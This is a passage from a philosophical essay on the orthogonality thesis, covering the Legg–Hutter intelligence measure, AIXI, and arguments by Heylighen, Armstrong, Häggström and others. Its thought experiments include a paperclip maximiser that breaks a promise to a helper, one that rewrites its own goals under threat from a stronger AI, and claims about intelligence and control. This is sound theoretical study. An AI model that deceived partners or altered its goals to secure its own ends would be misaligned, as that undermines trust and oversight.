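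The choice of reference machine affects which final goals earn a high Legg–Hutter score. A machine that gives a dedicated paperclip maker a score near the maximum may give an equally skilled staple maker a score near zero, so intelligence and final goals are not independent on this scale. Häggström's reply doesn't resolve this problem, because it concerns how an agent reasons, not how an examiner scores it.

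### Whether goals can vary on their own

In the formula, one can replace a reward function without changing anything else. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that goals are harder to separate from the rest of real intelligence. Evolution gave animals built-in preferences that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Such preferences also direct attention to the few features of a situation that matter.

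Heylighen thinks no agent could cope without such filters. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than there are particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An agent that judged every course of action only by its effect on one final goal would never finish evaluating its options.

This doesn't affect the argument about ideal agents, because the Legg–Hutter score ignores computing time, but it does matter for real agents. Still, the filters an agent needs may be only means to its goal. A good chess program ignores most moves because they are unlikely to help it win. A program for a variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces would need different filters, and it could learn them by playing. Heylighen also mentions the sound of a cracking twig, which can frighten an animal into stopping whatever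 it was doing. A paperclip maker would also have reason to react to signs of danger, since it can't make paperclips if it is destroyed.

Heylighen's argument does show that changing an agent's goal can make it less competent at first. Much of a real agent's knowledge is about how to achieve its present goal. For example, a chess champion would initially be mediocre at the losing variant of chess. This makes some combinations of skill and goal harder to reach, but not impossible.

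Heylighen applies the argument to large language models, which learn to predict human writing and so pick up human values along with knowledge. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

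This argument may be a good reason to expect certain goals from a certain kind of training, but it is weaker as a claim about what is possible. Human writing includes murder mysteries and the speeches of tyrants, and a model that predicts them well must be able to represent values that most authors reject. Heylighen also says that a model takes its goals from its users' prompts. If so, the same abilities already serve many different goals, within whatever limits the training sets.

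Heylighen also doubts that a single-minded maximiser could be very capable, because removing every obstacle to making paperclips would mean planning for an endless list of problems, such as hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. But an agent can be dangerous or successful without removing every obstacle. Factory managers face rust and storms too, and they concentrate on the most likely problems.

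### From ideal agents to real ones

AIXI is not computable, and a table that came close to its score would be too large to build. The claim that, for each reward function, some agent pursues it with great skill is therefore about mathematical functions. Armstrong tries to extend the claim to physical agents by imagining an agent like AIXI with some goal G, whose task is to design the best agent for achieving G that could exist in our world. The agent it designs would be a real-world agent with that goal.

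The design in the thought experiment would be the best one possible, but it could still be poor, because even a perfect designer can't make an efficient real-world agent with goal G if no such agent can exist. Armstrong makes a stronger argument by listing what else a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to believe, including that a human society with plenty of resources and a strong motive to achieve G could not do it. This is hard to believe for most goals that people can understand. For example, a society could probably count the grains of sand on Boracay if a credible threat gave it a reason to.

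A society threatened into counting sand would do so only to avoid the threat, so counting sand would not be its final goal. Armstrong proposes to solve this by combining the threatener and the threatened in one system. One component measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system when progress is slow, while the other component plans. The whole system then pursues G, although the planning component aims only to avoid punishment. Whether G counts as the system's final goal depends on whether we ascribe goals to the whole or to its parts.

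Armstrong also considers an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent agent with goal G could ask it about each available plan and choose the one that best served G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if very intelligent systems could have only certain goals, nobody could build such an oracle. This argument is persuasive as long as someone can build an oracle that answers honestly regardless of the questioner's goals. A critic who thinks that high intelligence brings moral motivation would expect the oracle to refuse some questions.

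Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people build. All superintelligent machines might end up with one of a few goals, or it might be impossible to give them goals from some large categories. Armstrong finds the first possibility very unlikely, because designers who wanted a different goal would do everything they could to prevent this. The second is harder to rule out, and Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. Armstrong concludes only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals.

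### Agents with reasons to change their goals

An agent's environment can also limit which goals it keeps. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong and a weak form of the thesis. In the strong form, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. In the weak form, each such combination is possible in some environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong form.

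One type of counterexample involves promises. Suppose a paperclip maximiser would gain 100 paperclips from Alice's help and promises her a payment that would cost it 20. Once Alice has helped, paying her would only reduce the number of paperclips, so the agent would break its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the agent gains nothing. But suppose Alice can inspect the agent's goals, and the agent rewrites them so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Alice can then see that it will pay her, so she helps, and the agent gains 80 paperclips after the payment. The agent therefore gets more paperclips by changing its original goal than by keeping it.

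Häggström's 2021 paper describes a more drastic case, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

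Miller and colleagues expect an agent to change its own goals when it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe those goals. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would not need to do this. Among many equally powerful rivals, each close to destruction, agents might have to give up almost everything they originally wanted, and could end up with nearly the same goals. Since it takes intelligence to recognise when a change would help, intelligence and final goals would not vary independently under these conditions.

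These cases are a real but limited problem for the strong form. Each begins with an intelligent agent that has the supposedly impossible goal, and Miller and colleagues agree that a highly intelligent agent could want only paperclips. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines other possible weaknesses, including goals that contradict themselves by referring to the agent and the messiness of human motivation.

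The Legg–Hutter framework can't represent the bargain with Alice directly, because an environment receives the agent's actions but not its policy. The framework also doesn't record a change of goal. An agent that makes paperclips for ten rounds and then protects ecosystems has one policy throughout, and its score is the same whichever goal we attribute to it.

### One agent for many rewards, or many agents with one goal each

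The four-step argument would have a problem even if its premises were true, because it uses "goal" to mean the environment's reward function in the premises and the agent's own final goal in the conclusion.

AIXI can pursue any reward function with great skill, but its final goal in every environment is reward. The reward function is part of the environment, so changing it does not change AIXI. For example, AIXI makes paperclips when they bring reward and stops when they don't. It therefore shows that one intelligent agent can serve many goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis requires many possible agents, each with its own final goal.

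The obvious repair is to build the goal into the agent, as Wyeth and Hutter do with the utility-based AIXI of *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Agents with different goals make forecasts in the same way and differ only in their utility functions. One such agent might care only about how many paperclips it observes. This differs from caring how many exist, since a picture of paperclips in front of its camera might do as well. Some discontinuous utility functions have no best policy, but this doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis, because very good policies can still exist.

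If an agent has its own final goal instead of pursuing reward, the Legg–Hutter score no longer measures its skill, because the agent can plan well and still score badly. A version of AIXI that plans perfectly to minimise reward has the lowest score of all. So if intelligence is literally what the score measures, the definition counts against the orthogonality thesis, which says that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. AIXI scores high but pursues reward, and an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips may score low.

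A paperclip maximiser that wrongly believed reward would bring it paperclips could still score highly, but it would be a poor example of an agent that predicts well.

To save the argument, one has to measure intelligence in some other way:

| Measure of intelligence | A perfect planner that wants only paperclips | Consequence for the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent actually collects (the Legg–Hutter score) | Low, unless reward helps it get paperclips | Fails for goals that conflict with reward |
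| Success at the agent's own goal | Highest | Holds for many goals, but makes levels hard to compare |
| Reward the same planner would collect if it wanted reward | Highest | Holds for planners that can take any goal |

Measuring intelligence by an agent's success at its own goal has odd results. An agent equally satisfied with every outcome succeeds perfectly whatever it does, so a stone with that goal would be maximally intelligent. The measure also can't be used to compare a good paperclip maker with a good chess player, because their goals differ in difficulty.

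The last measure in the table comes closest to what Bostrom means by intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter's agents all share one planner. This planner is AIXI when its utility function is total reward, so all of the agents have the highest possible intelligence on this measure. For these idealised agents, the thesis is true for every goal that a continuous utility function can express.

This result depends on how Wyeth and Hutter constructed the agents and on their proof that optimal policies exist, and very little on the definition of intelligence. A definition can allow for a highly intelligent agent that wants only paperclips, but it can't show that such an agent exists. The construction also assumes Hume's separation of belief and desire, since the forecasts and the utility function are independent parts. Someone who believes that full moral understanding necessarily motivates moral action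 will answer that these agents must lack such understanding. The mathematics doesn't refute this, though an agent without that understanding could still be very effective at making paperclips.

The construction also leaves out goals that are awkward for the thesis, such as wanting to be less intelligent as such. A utility function over histories depends only on what the agent does and observes, so it can't express a goal of this kind. Armstrong had to exclude such goals explicitly.

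A drawback of the measure for existing agents is that behaviour alone doesn't show which part of an agent is the planner and which is the goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The design of Wyeth and Hutter's agents shows which is which, but Armstrong points out that many other systems, including neural networks and people, have no clear and separate utility function. It is uncertain whether one could replace such a system's goal while keeping its planner, and Heylighen's argument gives some reason to doubt that this would always be easy.

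The same ambiguity affects a claim by Everitt and colleagues that Legg and Hutter's definition "measures what matters for control". They argue that if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with much greater Legg–Hutter intelligence will typically achieve its goal. This is plausible if intelligence means the quality of the agent's planner, but wrong if it means the score itself, because a paperclip maximiser with a score of 0 could easily defeat a mediocre reward-seeker with a positive score.

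### Possibility and likelihood

Suppose one training method produces agents with kind goals 999 times in 1,000, and another does so once in 1,000. The orthogonality thesis could be true in both cases, because it requires only that other combinations of intelligence and goals be possible. It gives no reason to expect one result rather than the other.

Writers sometimes conflate these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, argues that some of them defend the modest claim about theoretical possibility, then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Everitt and colleagues come close to this. They correctly infer from the thesis that an intelligent machine won't necessarily recognise a simplistic goal as pointless. They then write that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. This repeats the same point if "automatically"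 means "as a logical necessity", but if it means that such goals won't in fact emerge unless designers aim for them, it needs evidence about how designers build and train their systems.

The weights in the Legg–Hutter score determine how much success at each task counts towards an agent's score, so they aren't evidence of how often engineers will produce agents with each goal. The weights are larger for simpler reward functions, and Bostrom does expect an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, to be easier to build than one with human-like values. But how often engineers produce each goal depends on the training data, the rewards and what the developers are trying to make. If Heylighen is right about language models, training on human writing makes human-like values more likely than a simplicity weighting would suggest.

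Häggström describes a range of intermediate possibilities, crediting the idea to Armstrong. An agent's final goal may change as the agent reflects and modifies itself. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the agent could settle on almost any goal. If moral truths compel every intelligent agent, it can settle on only one. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of stable goals, each attracting agents that start with similar ones. Designers would then have some choice over a machine's eventual goal, but less than the thesis implies, and they would need to know which starting goals lead to which eventual ones.
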